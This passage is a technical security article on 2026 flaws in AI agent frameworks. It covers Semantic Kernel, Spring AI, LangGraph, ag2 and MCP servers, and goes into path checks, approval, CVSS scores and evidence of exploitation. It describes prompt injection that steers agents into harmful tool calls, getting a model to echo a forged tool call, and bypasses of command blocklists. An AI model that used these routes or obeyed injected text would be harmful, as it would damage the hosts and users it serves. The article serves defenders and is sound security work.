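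Some arguments have too many possible values to list. For these, Microsoft's guide recommends checking types and ranges, limiting the length of text, and using parameterised queries wherever another program will interpret the value. Requiring a maximum price to be a number between 0 and 10,000 keeps code out of that argument. A hotel's name, however, has to be free text. Limiting its length would make some attacks harder, but short code can still do harm, so the only dependable protection is to pass the name to the filter as data.

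An allowlist can also accept a value that this user isn't allowed to request. If it lists all of a company's customers, any customer's name will pass, so the hook has to compare the name with the customer who is signed in. It's better still for the application to supply the name itself, as it does with the cart number in the pizza agent.

GitHub may have had good reason to leave such a hook out of its advice on the search flaw. Each application chooses its own parameters, so no single check would fit them all, whereas a check on `localFilePath` did for the file flaw. A hook also doesn't protect a website that passes filters from an "advanced search" box straight to the store, because that doesn't involve an agent-callable function.

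### Choosing where to check

A hook can protect a library function without any change to the library, and one hook can cover every function in the agent. But whoever writes the hook has to predict what the function will do with each argument. Suppose an agent-callable function unpacks an archive (a single file that contains others). The hook can check the archive's own path, but the archive also contains a path for each file inside it, and those paths determine where the files go. Only code inside the function can check them in time. OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* describes a past flaw of this kind in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, where unpacking an archive from an untrusted source could overwrite files on the host.

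A check inside the function also covers every caller. The path might come from the model now and from a second agent or a saved memory later. AWS's *Design principles*, a guide to building agents, treats memory reads, tool output and messages between agents as untrusted, just like text from users. A developer who writes an agent-callable function should therefore put the path check next to the line that writes the file. Microsoft's fix added a path check inside the download function, even though it also stopped the model from calling that function.

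If the model doesn't need a function, leaving it out is the safest choice, because the developer then has no check to get wrong. In February 2026, a developer who couldn't upgrade could have withheld the download function by replacing Microsoft's `SessionsPythonPlugin` in the agent with a small plugin of their own. Its one marked function would have passed the model's Python code to `SessionsPythonPlugin`. The model could then have run code in the sandbox, but only the developer's own code could have transferred files. This would probably have been easier to get right than the path check GitHub suggested.

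An agent that has to save its own files needs a function that can write to the host, and that function needs a path check. A hook is most useful as a second layer of protection, or as a temporary fix when the faulty function belongs to someone else.

### Human approval

An application can also require a person's approval before it runs a function. Agent Framework, like Semantic Kernel, runs functions without approval by default, but Microsoft recommends requiring approval for high-risk ones. Its guide tells developers to consider whether a function has side effects or handles sensitive data, whether its effects are reversible, and how broad they are.

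File transfers clearly need approval by these criteria, because they change the host's disk or copy data from it, and overwriting a file may be irreversible. A person who saw a request to save a script in the Windows Startup folder would have a good chance of stopping the attack.

User approval is a weaker defense against the flaw in the hotel search. The search only reads records, the data isn't sensitive and nothing needs undoing, so a developer who followed the guide would reasonably let it run without approval. Even with approval turned on, the user would have had to notice code in a city name after approving perhaps dozens of ordinary searches.

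Each approval also takes time. If an agent makes 200 function calls a day and a person spends 15 seconds on each, checking them takes 50 minutes. People who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them, and an agent that works overnight has to wait until someone wakes up. These are good reasons to require approval for only a few functions.

Argument checks can reduce the number of approval requests. In the chart example, the application could automatically accept a new file in `/srv/agent/out`, refuse anything outside that directory, and ask a person only before replacing an existing file. The request should show the canonical path that the function will use and shouldn't rely on the model's explanation, since an attacker who can control the path through prompt injection can also make the model give a reassuring reason for it.

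Microsoft has also added a more automatic method, FIDES, to Agent Framework. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), it labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries these labels through the agent's function calls. The application can then apply a policy before a sensitive function runs. A path check doesn't identify who chose a path, so it accepts a false report as long as the file goes in the permitted directory. With labels, the application could detect that text from an untrusted web page had influenced the request.

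In the same announcement, Microsoft dismisses "a hand-rolled allowlist" as a heuristic that isn't deterministic and fails silently. That description doesn't fit the checks above. `checked_path` always gives the same answer for the same path and the same files on disk, and it raises an error when it refuses a path. Microsoft's own security guide recommends allowlists for arguments. The criticism makes more sense for a list of tools the agent may use, which can't stop an attacker from misusing a permitted tool.

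### A disputed bypass

Security researcher Ponte (2026) argued in April that Microsoft's fix for the file-transfer flaw didn't work. In *The Orchestration Trust Gap*, he claimed that checks that inspect only plain strings can be evaded, and reported six ways to bypass the fix. By his account, he reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 March, and Microsoft closed the case on 8 April as "Developer Error" on the grounds that the framework isn't responsible for sanitizing a function's input.

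Ponte's general point about checks is correct. He publishes a hook that searches string arguments for suspicious characters and lets all other types through. If the function behind the hook accepts other types, a path passed as one of those types can reach it unchecked. The first step of the path check prevents this by rejecting any value of the wrong type.

Ponte presents this hook as Microsoft's repair, but it doesn't match the repair that Microsoft released. According to Microsoft (2026) and Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592*, the plugin itself resolves the path and compares it with a list of permitted directories, rather than searching for suspicious characters. The download function also declares its path as a string, so the plugin's check receives a string whatever form the model's argument had earlier. In the repaired version, the model can't call the download function at all, and a flaw in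 a hook couldn't reverse that change.

Ponte may have confused the fix with GitHub's workaround, which does use a hook. But GitHub told developers to check the path against an allowlist, and the hook Ponte criticises is a blocklist.

The version numbers are a bigger problem for the claim. Most of Ponte's recorded tests used versions 1.47.0 and 1.48.0 of the .NET SDK, and his timeline gives 21 April 2026 as the release date of 1.48.0. Microsoft repaired the flaw in version 1.71.0. NuGet's *Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core 1.75.0* (2026), a page from the main catalogue of .NET packages, dates 1.71.0 to 16 February 2026, 1.74.0 to 20 March and 1.75.0 to 29 April. A copy of Microsoft's release notes shows that version 1.53.1 was about six months old in December 2025. Versions 1.47.0 and 1.48.0 must have come out even earlier, well before the repair, so an attack that works on them is no evidence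 that the repair failed.

In one recording, Ponte reports, an ordinary prompt led the model to overwrite `Program.cs`, a file containing the application's own source code, on version 1.74.0, which includes the repair. He doesn't name the function that the model called in his summary of the run. If it was a file-writing function that his test program had exposed, the run shows only that Semantic Kernel will execute an unsafe function when a developer offers one to the model. A bypass of the repair would have to go through `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which he doesn't mention in the summary.

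This would also explain the phrase "Developer Error". Microsoft's guide for Agent Framework describes security as a shared responsibility and makes developers responsible for validating inputs and configuring tools. Under that division, the original flaw was Microsoft's fault because Microsoft had exposed the download function, but developers are at fault for unchecked functions in their own programs. Many developers would probably prefer an SDK that made it harder to leave a function unchecked.

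Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered Ponte in public. Its own account of the flaws, published 12 days after his paper, doesn't mention him and still recommends upgrading. Ponte is therefore the only source for why the case was closed. He also says Agent Framework 1.0 has the same weakness, but all five recordings he lists are of Semantic Kernel.

The replacement hook that Ponte offers also has faults. It resolves the path but then checks only whether it starts with the permitted directory's path, so if that directory is called `appdata`, the hook would accept a file in `appdata-old`. It also checks only the functions on a fixed list, which omits `DownloadFileAsync`, the function at issue in CVE-2026-25592. A developer who copied the hook to protect an unpatched version would have left that function unprotected.

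### Denying directories by default

Ponte also accuses Microsoft of fixing related problems without announcing them, and his evidence for this is better. He points to a change titled "[Breaking] Harden DocumentPlugin security defaults with deny-by-default AllowedDirectories". `DocumentPlugin`, a Semantic Kernel plugin that reads and writes Word documents, now refuses every directory until the developer lists the permitted ones. Microsoft's developers marked the change as "breaking" because existing applications stop working without that list.

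Ponte dates the change to 18 March, six days before he contacted Microsoft, so if his dates are right, the change can't have been a response to his report. He also says he tested the change in version 1.48.0 and found it incomplete, but that version predates it.

He may still have been right that the first attempt needed more work. Microsoft's *dotnet 1.76.0*, the release notes for a later version, lists a fix to the "path validation order" in `DocumentPlugin`. The notes don't explain what was wrong, but the title suggests that the plugin performed its checks in the wrong order. This can matter because comparing a path with the permitted directory is useless if the path isn't yet in its final form.

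Microsoft's developers explained why they chose such defaults in a Python change from the same spring. Semantic Kernel can load parts of a workflow from other Python modules, and the developers had added an allowlist of modules that was off by default. Microsoft's *Default Dapr module allowlist to semantic_kernel prefix* changed the default to permit only Semantic Kernel's own modules, under the principle "restrict first, let developers widen as needed".

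An optional allowlist protects developers who read the documentation closely, and they are probably the least likely to give an agent unsafe file access. With a restrictive default, a developer who hasn't read the documentation gets an error message, looks up the setting and has to decide which directories the agent needs.

Version 1.76.0 extended the same policy to `CloudDrivePlugin`, which uploads files from the host to online storage. Like the upload function in `SessionsPythonPlugin`, it could send a private file somewhere an attacker might read it. Its own `AllowedUploadDirectories` setting now denies every directory by default.

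## The same faults in other agent frameworks

In March 2026, a few weeks after Semantic Kernel's flaws became public, the developers of Spring AI fixed almost the same fault in a search filter. Spring AI adds language models and vector stores to programs built with Spring, a popular Java framework. Like Semantic Kernel's in-memory store, its `SimpleVectorStore` has no database behind it and has to apply filters itself. According to Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026), an attacker could run code through a filter's key, the name of the field to compare.

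### A field name that ran as code

`SimpleVectorStore` converted each filter into SpEL, the Spring Expression Language, which Java developers use for short expressions in settings and annotations. A filter for hotels in Paris looked roughly like this:

```text
#metadata['city'] == 'Paris'
```

Here `#metadata` holds a record's fields, `city` is the key and `Paris` is the value. SpEL can also create Java objects and call their methods, so an attacker can do about as much with it as with Python. The store put the key between quotation marks without escaping it, so a quotation mark in the key could end the string early and turn the text after it into code. An apostrophe in the city could do the same in the hotel agent.

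The hotel agent's design would have been safe from this flaw, because its developer chose the field `city` and the model supplied only "Paris". Spring says the flaw affects only applications that use `SimpleVectorStore` and take a key from user input. A search page with a drop-down menu of fields takes a key this way, because the browser sends the chosen field name to the server as text, and an attacker can send any other text instead. Security Point Break's *Spring AI Patches Critical RCE Flaw in SimpleVectorStore* suggests another likely route, a public search service that accepts whole filters from its users and forwards them to the store.

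An agent could open a third route if the model supplies the key as well as the value. Instead of declaring separate parameters for city, price and star rating, a developer might find it convenient to write one general function that takes a `field` and a `value`. This route is easy to protect because the developer knows every field in advance and can check the key against a short allowlist, although no such list exists for many values, such as hotel names.

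Semantic Kernel's repaired filter function quotes the value but not the field name. If a developer copied it into a function where the model picks the field, the validator would be the only protection.

| | Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | Spring AI, CVE-2026-22738 |
|---|---|---|
| Language that ran the filter | Python | SpEL |
| Unescaped part | The value, such as "Paris" | The key, such as "city" |
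| Condition for an attack | The model fills in a search argument, or the application accepts whole filters | The application uses outside text as a key |
| Repair | Quotes the value and restricts the code in a filter | Changes how the store evaluates filters |

In its release notes, Spring says only that the new versions improve the store's "filter evaluation logic", according to Security Point Break. Spring's developers might have escaped the key, restricted what SpEL could do or stopped using it for filters. Some of these fixes would be stronger than others, as they were in Semantic Kernel, but Spring tells users they only need to upgrade.

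Both stores came with advice against using them in production. Spring's documentation describes `SimpleVectorStore` as suitable only for tests and demonstrations, which is clearer than Microsoft's earlier advice about its own store. This intended use probably contributed to both flaws. A demonstration should work without a database, and the quickest way to apply a filter without one is to pass it to an evaluator that the language or framework already provides. The developers may also have expected every filter in a demonstration to come from someone they trusted.

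### The same mistake in front of a database

Nine days before the `SimpleVectorStore` advisory, Spring published one about filters for database-backed stores. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) explains that Spring AI inserted users' values into queries written in JSONPath, a language for finding values in JSON data. Spring AI didn't escape quotation marks or the operators `&&` ("and") and `||` ("or"), so a value could change the query's logic. JSONPath can't start a program, so an attacker could gain access to documents but not to the host.

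That access can still be serious. Suppose that an accounting firm keeps every client's documents in one store, and its application adds the client's name to each search:

```text
client == "Acme" && topic == "tax"
```

JSONPath evaluates `&&` before `||`, so an attacker who controls the topic text but not the client's name could override both the topic and client conditions by adding `||` and a condition that is always true to the topic.

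Semantic Kernel's in-memory store was better in this one respect, because changing the topic filter left a separate client filter intact. In Spring AI, an attacker with an account on the application could use the flaw to bypass this kind of separation between customers.

A related flaw, CVE-2026-22730, affected filters for MariaDB, a SQL database. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-22730* (2026) says an attacker could bypass access controls and run any SQL command. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22730* (2026), a copy of the official record, rates the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, so an attacker might have been able to change or delete data as well as read it.

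As with other SQL injections, the permissions of the application's database account limit what the injected commands can do. If an administrator has allowed that account to write files, an attacker can make MariaDB save query results to a file, which brings the injection closer to code execution.

In late April, after the first repairs, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reported that several of Spring AI's filter converters still failed to escape keys and values properly. Each converter produces queries in a different language with its own special characters, so correct escaping in one doesn't protect the others. A developer who upgraded after the first advisory needed two more upgrades within six weeks.

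| Flaw | What read the filter | What an attacker could do | Repaired Spring AI versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22729 | A database, as JSONPath | Read other users' documents | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-22730 | MariaDB, as SQL | Run SQL commands | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-22738 | Spring, as SpEL | Run code on the server | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 |
| CVE-2026-40967 | Several databases | Change the query | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |

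### From a database query to code in LangGraph

A database filter can still lead to code execution if the host does something dangerous with the results. The security company Check Point found this problem in LangGraph, a framework for multi-step agents from the makers of LangChain. Its "checkpointer" saves an agent's state after each step so the agent can resume later. The function `get_state_history()` retrieves the saved states and accepts a filter.

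The attack on agents that used SQLite, a small database, had two stages.

1. The attacker supplied a filter that changed the SQL query (CVE-2025-67644), and so controlled the data that LangGraph received as a saved state.
2. LangGraph deserialized this data, which means that it rebuilt Python objects from stored bytes. A second flaw (CVE-2026-28277) allowed the attacker's data to run code on the server during this process.

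The attack required both flaws, because the SQL injection by itself affected only the database, and an attacker could exploit the deserialization flaw only by getting malicious data into a saved state. LangGraph's developers fixed the SQL injection in `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 and the deserialization flaw in `langgraph` 1.0.10. Installing only the first update would have broken this chain but left the deserialization flaw open to anyone who found another way to alter the saved states.

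Check Point reports about 46.5 million monthly downloads of LangGraph, but far fewer applications would have been vulnerable. An application was vulnerable only if it let users control the filter passed to `get_state_history()` and used either the SQLite checkpointer or the Redis checkpointer, which had its own injection flaw. This chain didn't affect LangChain's hosted service, which uses PostgreSQL.

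### The August 2026 disclosures

Check Point researchers Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented more flaws of this kind at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They studied frameworks including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK and Microsoft Agent Framework. In the Claroty podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal said they had reported 21 findings and received 12 CVE numbers.

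Several of the flaws involved deserialization, which means rebuilding objects from saved data. A framework that saves an agent's memory labels each item with its type, such as "Date", so that it can rebuild the item later. This is safe if the framework rebuilds only a few approved types. If it accepts any label, an attacker who can influence the saved data can make it create an object of almost any Python class, and creating some objects has side effects such as running a command.

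In LangChain, Tal explained, the attacker asked the agent to call a tool with particular arguments. LangChain saved the call in the agent's memory, and when it reloaded the memory, it created an object of a class the attacker had chosen. The request could get past a prompt scanner because agents routinely call tools. As with the hotel filter, a value that should have remained data determined what the host did.

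By Tal's account, this attack worked on any LangChain agent that saved its memory and loaded it again, whatever tools it had. Tal's claim that it worked on every LangChain agent is therefore a little too broad. But many agents do save and reload their memory, and their developers had less reason to suspect this feature than a plugin that writes files.

Microsoft Agent Framework had a related problem. Tal said that the findings concerned a prerelease version and that Microsoft redesigned how the framework saved data. Developers who move from Semantic Kernel to Agent Framework 1.0 or later should therefore get the new design, but anyone still running an early preview should upgrade.

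The CrewAI flaw came from a library function that CrewAI's developers called to extract text from PDFs. The function also processed images, fonts and compressed data, using a vulnerable parser that Tal dated to 2005. An attacker could exploit the flaw by getting an agent to read a malicious PDF. As in AutoJack, the attack would have worked even if the model ignored every instruction in the document, because opening the file caused the harm.

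Tal said most of these flaws were easy to repair, and described missing checks and wrong calculations. Tal expects AI models that find and fix vulnerabilities to remove many such mistakes, but thinks most important projects may take up to three years to adopt these models. Maintainers still have to review the reports and release the repairs, and Tal had seen a process for this at almost none of the projects the researchers examined.

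### Shell commands and incomplete blocklists

In November 2026, the mistake in Semantic Kernel's original validator appeared again in ag2, an agent framework that began as an offshoot of AutoGen. Its `ShellAdapter` sends commands to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, after a filter checks them. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), the filter didn't block line breaks. A shell treats the text after a line break as a new command, so an attacker could add a second command after a permitted one.

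The official record classifies the flaw as both command injection and an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. ag2's developers fixed it in version 1.1.1. The record also lists affected versions of the `autogen` package but no fixed version, so developers who installed ag2 under that name presumably have to switch packages.

Adding line breaks to the blocklist would correct this omission, but a function with a narrow purpose can avoid the shell altogether. A Python function that searches a file for a word could do this:

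```python
subprocess.run(["grep", "--", word, "hotels.txt"])
```

Python starts the `grep` search program directly and passes it each item in the list as a separate argument. No shell reads `word`, so a line break in it can't begin another command. Because of the two hyphens, `grep` treats the next item as a search pattern, even if it looks like an option.

Coding agents can't always work this way, because developers want them to write and run whole commands. Many of these agents check a command's text against a list of dangerous patterns before passing it to the Bash shell. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) summarises a survey in which the security company Adversa AI got past such checks in 10 of 11 popular coding and computer-use agents. Adversa AI named the problem GuardFall.

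The checks failed because they examined the command as the model wrote it, before Bash expanded and rewrote parts of it. A command that looks harmless when checked can therefore be destructive when run. Adversa AI identified five classes of bypass, including commands placed inside other commands and ordinary utilities used with destructive options. Some agents split the command into its parts before checking it, which helped but didn't stop every class.

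The exception was Continue, whose check evaluates a command in several components and blocked every bypass that Adversa AI tried. Someone may still find a sixth class of bypass. An agent that runs arbitrary commands needs a sandbox even if its filter is good, because a sandbox limits the damage without having to predict how Bash will interpret a command.

### File paths outside the intended folder

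Langflow, a tool for building workflows around language models, had a fault similar to the missing path check in Semantic Kernel's download function. Sandle (2026) reports in *Langflow flaw* that Langflow's upload feature let an attacker write files anywhere on the system. Semantic Kernel's download function was also exposed to the model, whereas Sandle describes an ordinary upload feature and doesn't mention a model calling it.

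Closer parallels are common among MCP servers, because every function they list is meant for a model to call. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) tested 273 open-source servers and confirmed 253 bugs in 118 of them, including 64 cases of path traversal.

The researchers also showed that an attacker can control a tool's arguments precisely. They gave a model text in the format of a tool call and asked it to repeat the text exactly. The framework couldn't distinguish the repeated text from a real tool call, so it ran the call. The trick worked in six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft Agent Framework. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool's arguments are safe just because they are correctly formatted.

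*ToFu* is also the name of the researchers' testing program. It uses fuzzing, which means running software many times with altered inputs to see whether it misbehaves. *ToFu* compares a tool's behaviour with its description, because ordinary fuzzers look for crashes and a tool that reads a private file by mistake usually doesn't crash. For a tool that reads files "within the workspace", the test goes as follows.

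1. A language model reads the tool's description, chooses suitable checks from a fixed set of 74 and prepares the first inputs.
2. The fuzzer runs the tool for 60 seconds, changing the inputs as it goes.
3. In Python servers, software hooks record every file that the tool opens.
4. *ToFu* resolves each path to its canonical form and reports a violation if the file is outside the workspace.

The hooks don't work in JavaScript servers, so *ToFu* mostly relies there on whether the tool accepts an input it should have rejected. This is weaker evidence, because a tool might accept a strange path and then do nothing with it. The researchers therefore reviewed all 508 of *ToFu*'s reports by hand. They rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left the 253 bugs.

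Four of the servers damaged the researchers' test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another, which manages notes, followed a path out of its folder. A third closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and the fourth started processes without limit. The researchers recommend running such tests in a sandbox.

### What the counts measure

The *ToFu* figures suggest that 43% of MCP servers have a security bug, but most of the bugs are much less serious than the flaws in Semantic Kernel.

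| Kind of bug | Confirmed bugs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns unescaped text that another program might treat as code or markup |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool uses a file outside the intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An attacker can add false entries to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts a network address that it should refuse |
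| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data that it should keep private |
| Command injection | 3 | Text in an argument runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file after use |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total. Path traversal and command injection, the kinds closest to Semantic Kernel's flaws, make up 26%. Only three bugs let an argument run as a system command. On this evidence, unchecked file paths are common in agents' tools and direct command injection is fairly rare.

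The sample is also selective. Ananto and colleagues began with a catalogue of 13,875 MCP records. After removing duplicates, abandoned projects, unpopular projects and languages that *ToFu* couldn't test, they found 1,404 repositories that offered at least one tool. They could install and start 482 of these, and only 273 had a tool that ran successfully without being blocked by a missing password, account or outside service.

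The final sample therefore contains few servers that connect to a company's email or customer records, because those normally need a login. Their developers might be more careful, but these servers also give an attacker more to steal. The 43% figure can't be applied to them, since their rate could be higher or lower.

The true number of bugs in the sampled servers is probably higher. When the researchers tested 34 servers for 24 hours each, they found 22 of the 253 bugs, none of which had appeared in the first minute. On many servers that other programs flagged and *ToFu* didn't, *ToFu* never reached the tool's main code because the server failed to start or rejected every input.

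Different methods also find different problems. When Ananto and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 5 to review the same 273 servers, it flagged 119, almost as many as *ToFu*. But only 71 servers were on both lists, and the researchers didn't check the model's other reports by hand. Cisco's scanner flagged 46 servers, mostly because it looks for different things, such as descriptions of powerful tools.

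Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. A program called VIPER-MCP looks for routes from a tool's arguments to dangerous operations and has an agent try to exploit them. It found possible routes in 48 servers and confirmed an exploit in 11. Four of those 11 exploits used tools whose stated purpose is to run code or commands, and *ToFu* reported nothing on those servers. Running code isn't a bug in such a tool, but an agent that has the tool and reads untrusted web pages is still dangerous.

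VIPER-MCP's 11 exploits don't measure how many servers an attacker could reach through a model, either. On one server, its agent tested a suspicious route with an ordinary public web address, so the test produced no harmful result to confirm. AgentFuzz, a 2025 program that Ananto and colleagues cite, also works through the model, steering it towards dangerous operations in an agent's code. *ToFu* bypasses the model and supplies hostile arguments directly. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it doesn't estimate how often a prompt injection would deliver those arguments.

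A rate for deployed agents would also have to account for how people run them. A path traversal bug may expose nothing of value in a container that holds only public hotel listings, but it could expose every saved password on a developer's laptop. *ToFu* counts the server once in both cases, however many users it has.

Adversa AI's result has similar limits. Its sample of eleven popular agents is enough to show that checking a command's text is a weak and widespread defence, but too small to estimate a percentage for all agents. A bypassed filter also does less harm if the agent runs in a sandbox or asks for approval. Check Point's 21 findings can't be used to calculate a rate, because the researchers were looking for flaws in a handful of well-known frameworks.

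Counting published CVEs instead would miss some serious flaws. Porat and Tal also found two flaws in the system Cloudflare uses to run customers' code, which Tal said could expose one customer's secrets to another. Cloudflare rated both as critical, fixed them and paid the researchers, but published no CVE or advisory. Developers can also install this software on their own servers, and Tal pointed out that anyone still running an old version would have no official notice to upgrade.

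## Severity, affected versions and signs of an attack

GitHub published its advisory for the file-transfer flaw on 6 February 2026, ten days before Microsoft released a fixed .NET version, and the official record at first named the wrong version as the fix. GitHub published its advisory for the search-filter flaw on 19 February.

| Date in 2026 | Flaw | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | File transfer | Microsoft releases .NET version 1.70.0 |
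| 6 February | File transfer | GitHub publishes the advisory, and the official record gives 1.70.0 as the fix |
| 10 February | Search filter | Microsoft releases Python version 1.39.4, which contains the fix |
| 16 February | File transfer | Microsoft releases .NET version 1.71.0, which contains the fix |
| 18 February | File transfer | GitHub corrects the record to 1.71.0 |
| 19 February | Search filter | GitHub publishes the advisory |
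| 10 March | Search filter | Microsoft publishes its own entry |
| 7 May | Both | Microsoft publishes its technical account |
| 29 June | File transfer | The Python community's advisory database adds an entry |

Version 1.70.0 was already two weeks old when NIST listed it as the fixed version, so a developer running it would have concluded that there was nothing to do. NIST's listing changed to 1.71.0 twelve days later, according to the change history at OpenCVE, a service that tracks vulnerability records. Python developers could update before the search-filter advisory came out, because Microsoft had released 1.39.4 nine days earlier, according to the security company Wiz.

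| Flaw | Package | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Search filter (CVE-2026-26030) | `semantic-kernel` (Python) | Before 1.39.4 |
| File transfer (CVE-2026-25592) | `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core` (.NET) | Before 1.71.0 |
| File transfer (CVE-2026-25592) | `semantic-kernel` (Python) | Before 1.39.3 |

A Python developer who installs version 1.39.4 or later therefore gets both fixes. The Python listing for the file-transfer flaw is easy to miss, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), the Python community database's entry, appeared almost five months after the advisory.

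.NET developers have two packages to check. The text of GitHub's advisory tells them to upgrade `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core`, which contains the plugin. But the advisory's structured data, which automated scanners read, lists `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core`. NuGet normally treats a required version as a minimum, so a developer could upgrade the core package to 1.71.0 and keep an older plugin package. A scanner that relied on the structured data would then report the application as fixed even though it still contained the old download function. NuGet's *Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core 1.80.0-preview* lists the plugin package's 1.71.0 release only as `1.71.0-preview`.

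On the day of the search-filter advisory, Microsoft urged teams to move to Agent Framework instead. Teams that do so should check that no machine has version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2 of the `agent-framework` Python package. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these two releases from November 2026 stole Azure and GitHub credentials when Python started.

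### Working out the score

Both flaws have the same ratings in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. An attacker can exploit either flaw over a network with low privileges and no action by another user, and the attack complexity is low. The possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated high for all three. The scope is "changed", meaning the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, here from the SDK to the host.

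CVSS assigns a number to each rating and calculates the score from these numbers in four steps. Network access is 0.85, low complexity 0.77, low privileges 0.68 (when the scope changes), no user interaction 0.85 and each high impact 0.56.

```text
exploitability  = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.11
combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56)^3 = 0.915
impact          = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)^15 = 6.05
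score           = 1.08 × (3.11 + 6.05) = 9.89, rounded up to 9.9
```

Croatia's national computer emergency team publishes the same component scores, 6.0 for impact and 3.1 for exploitability. The changed scope raises the overall score considerably. If the scope were unchanged and the other ratings stayed the same, the CVSS score would be 8.8.

Some records show a score of 10, including the official one for the file-transfer flaw, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026). The ratings printed next to that 10 work out to 9.9, so someone may have rounded it to a whole number. But the formula also gives 10 if the attacker needs no privileges, and Microsoft's March entry is unclear about whether they are needed. In it, Microsoft explains the low-privilege rating by saying that any authenticated attacker could exploit the filter flaw, then describes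 an attacker who runs code "without needing to sign in". Whether an attacker must sign in depends on the application. A hotel finder on a public website may let anyone chat with it, while a company's internal agent probably requires a login.

Prompt injection doesn't fit the other ratings very well either. If an attacker hides instructions in a hotel listing, nothing happens until a user searches for hotels. A scorer could reasonably count that search as user interaction, which would make the score 9.0. If the model refuses most injected instructions, a scorer might rate the complexity as high, which would make it 8.5. The flaws would still be serious at either score.

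Microsoft also published a "temporal" score of 8.6 for the filter flaw, which reflects the official fix and the lack of a proven exploit in March. Microsoft researchers demonstrated an exploit in May. Changing the exploit rating from "unproven" to "proof of concept" raises the score to 8.9, but Microsoft had not revised the entry since 12 March. Microsoft labels the flaw "Important", although any base score of 9.0 or more is critical under CVSS.

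None of these numbers shows whether a particular application is at risk. An agent that never uses the in-memory store can't run a malicious filter through it, even if the installed package has a score of 9.9. Kentico's customers had the vulnerable package but not the plugin, and Kentico's score of 0 for them was a more useful guide than the published one. The base score also doesn't account for what the host contains, so an agent on an empty test machine gets the same 9.9 as one that has credentials for a company's customer database.

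### Two labels for the filter flaw

GitHub classed the search-filter flaw as code injection, while Microsoft classed it as an "exposed dangerous method or function". Both labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of the kinds of mistake that cause security flaws.

Code injection better describes the flaw in the hotel agent, where a city name became part of a program. Microsoft's label fits the attack in its March entry better, because there a website accepts whole filter strings from users. The dangerous function in that case is the store's filter feature, which the website exposes to anyone who can submit a search.

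The exposed-function label would have suited the file-transfer flaw better, because an exposed function caused it, but the official record classes that flaw only as path traversal. A team that searched its vulnerability reports for exposed functions would find the filter flaw but miss the file-transfer flaw.

### Evidence of real attacks

None of the official records lists a real attack on either flaw, but most date from the first weeks after the advisories. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the file-transfer flaw by 9 February, three days after its advisory, and none of the search-filter flaw by 20 February, one day after its advisory. In March, Microsoft marked the search-filter flaw as not exploited and rated exploitation "unlikely". In April, OpenCVE showed that the file-transfer flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are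 known to have used.

Microsoft described no victims in its May account, which leaves open whether anyone has used the attack against a real company. The researchers showed that it works under the conditions Microsoft set up by opening Calculator on their own machine. They then released the vulnerable hotel agent as a public security challenge, in which players run the agent on their own computers and try to write a prompt that gets past both the model and the filter's validator. The challenge is good training for defenders, but it also gives attackers a realistic target to practise on.

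The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so a rising score is not evidence that attacks have occurred. According to the vulnerability database CVElogic, the estimate for the file-transfer flaw rose from 0.05% to 1.95% on 15 June. CVElogic interpreted the rise as "growing attacker interest", but a change to the forecasting model or the publicity from Microsoft's account could also explain it. Even after the rise, the forecast gave about a 98% chance that nobody would exploit the flaw in the following month.

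Attackers are interested in this kind of software. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes real attacks on exposed AI systems, including gateways built with LiteLLM, which pass an application's requests to different model providers. The attackers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported attacks on Langflow, the workflow tool, in *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity*.

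Langflow and LiteLLM run as servers with recognisable web addresses, so an attacker can scan the internet for them and send each one the same request. Semantic Kernel is a library inside other people's applications, so an attacker has to find an application that uses it, work out which functions its agent can call, and write a prompt that its model will follow. CISA rated both Semantic Kernel flaws as not automatable, which is consistent with this. The extra work would also make any attacks more targeted, and an attack on one company is less likely to become public.

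Vulnerable versions were still widely downloaded months after the repairs. Python version 1.36.0, which has both flaws, was the most downloaded release over one quarter in mid-2026, with about 487,000 downloads, or 6.1% of the total, according to Pepy, a site that counts Python package downloads. The repaired version, 1.39.4, accounted for 4.2%. These figures include automated builds, which may download the same package many times a day, so they don't show how many agents were exposed. They suggest that many projects had pinned the dependency to an old version and not looked at it since.

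### Searching the period of exposure

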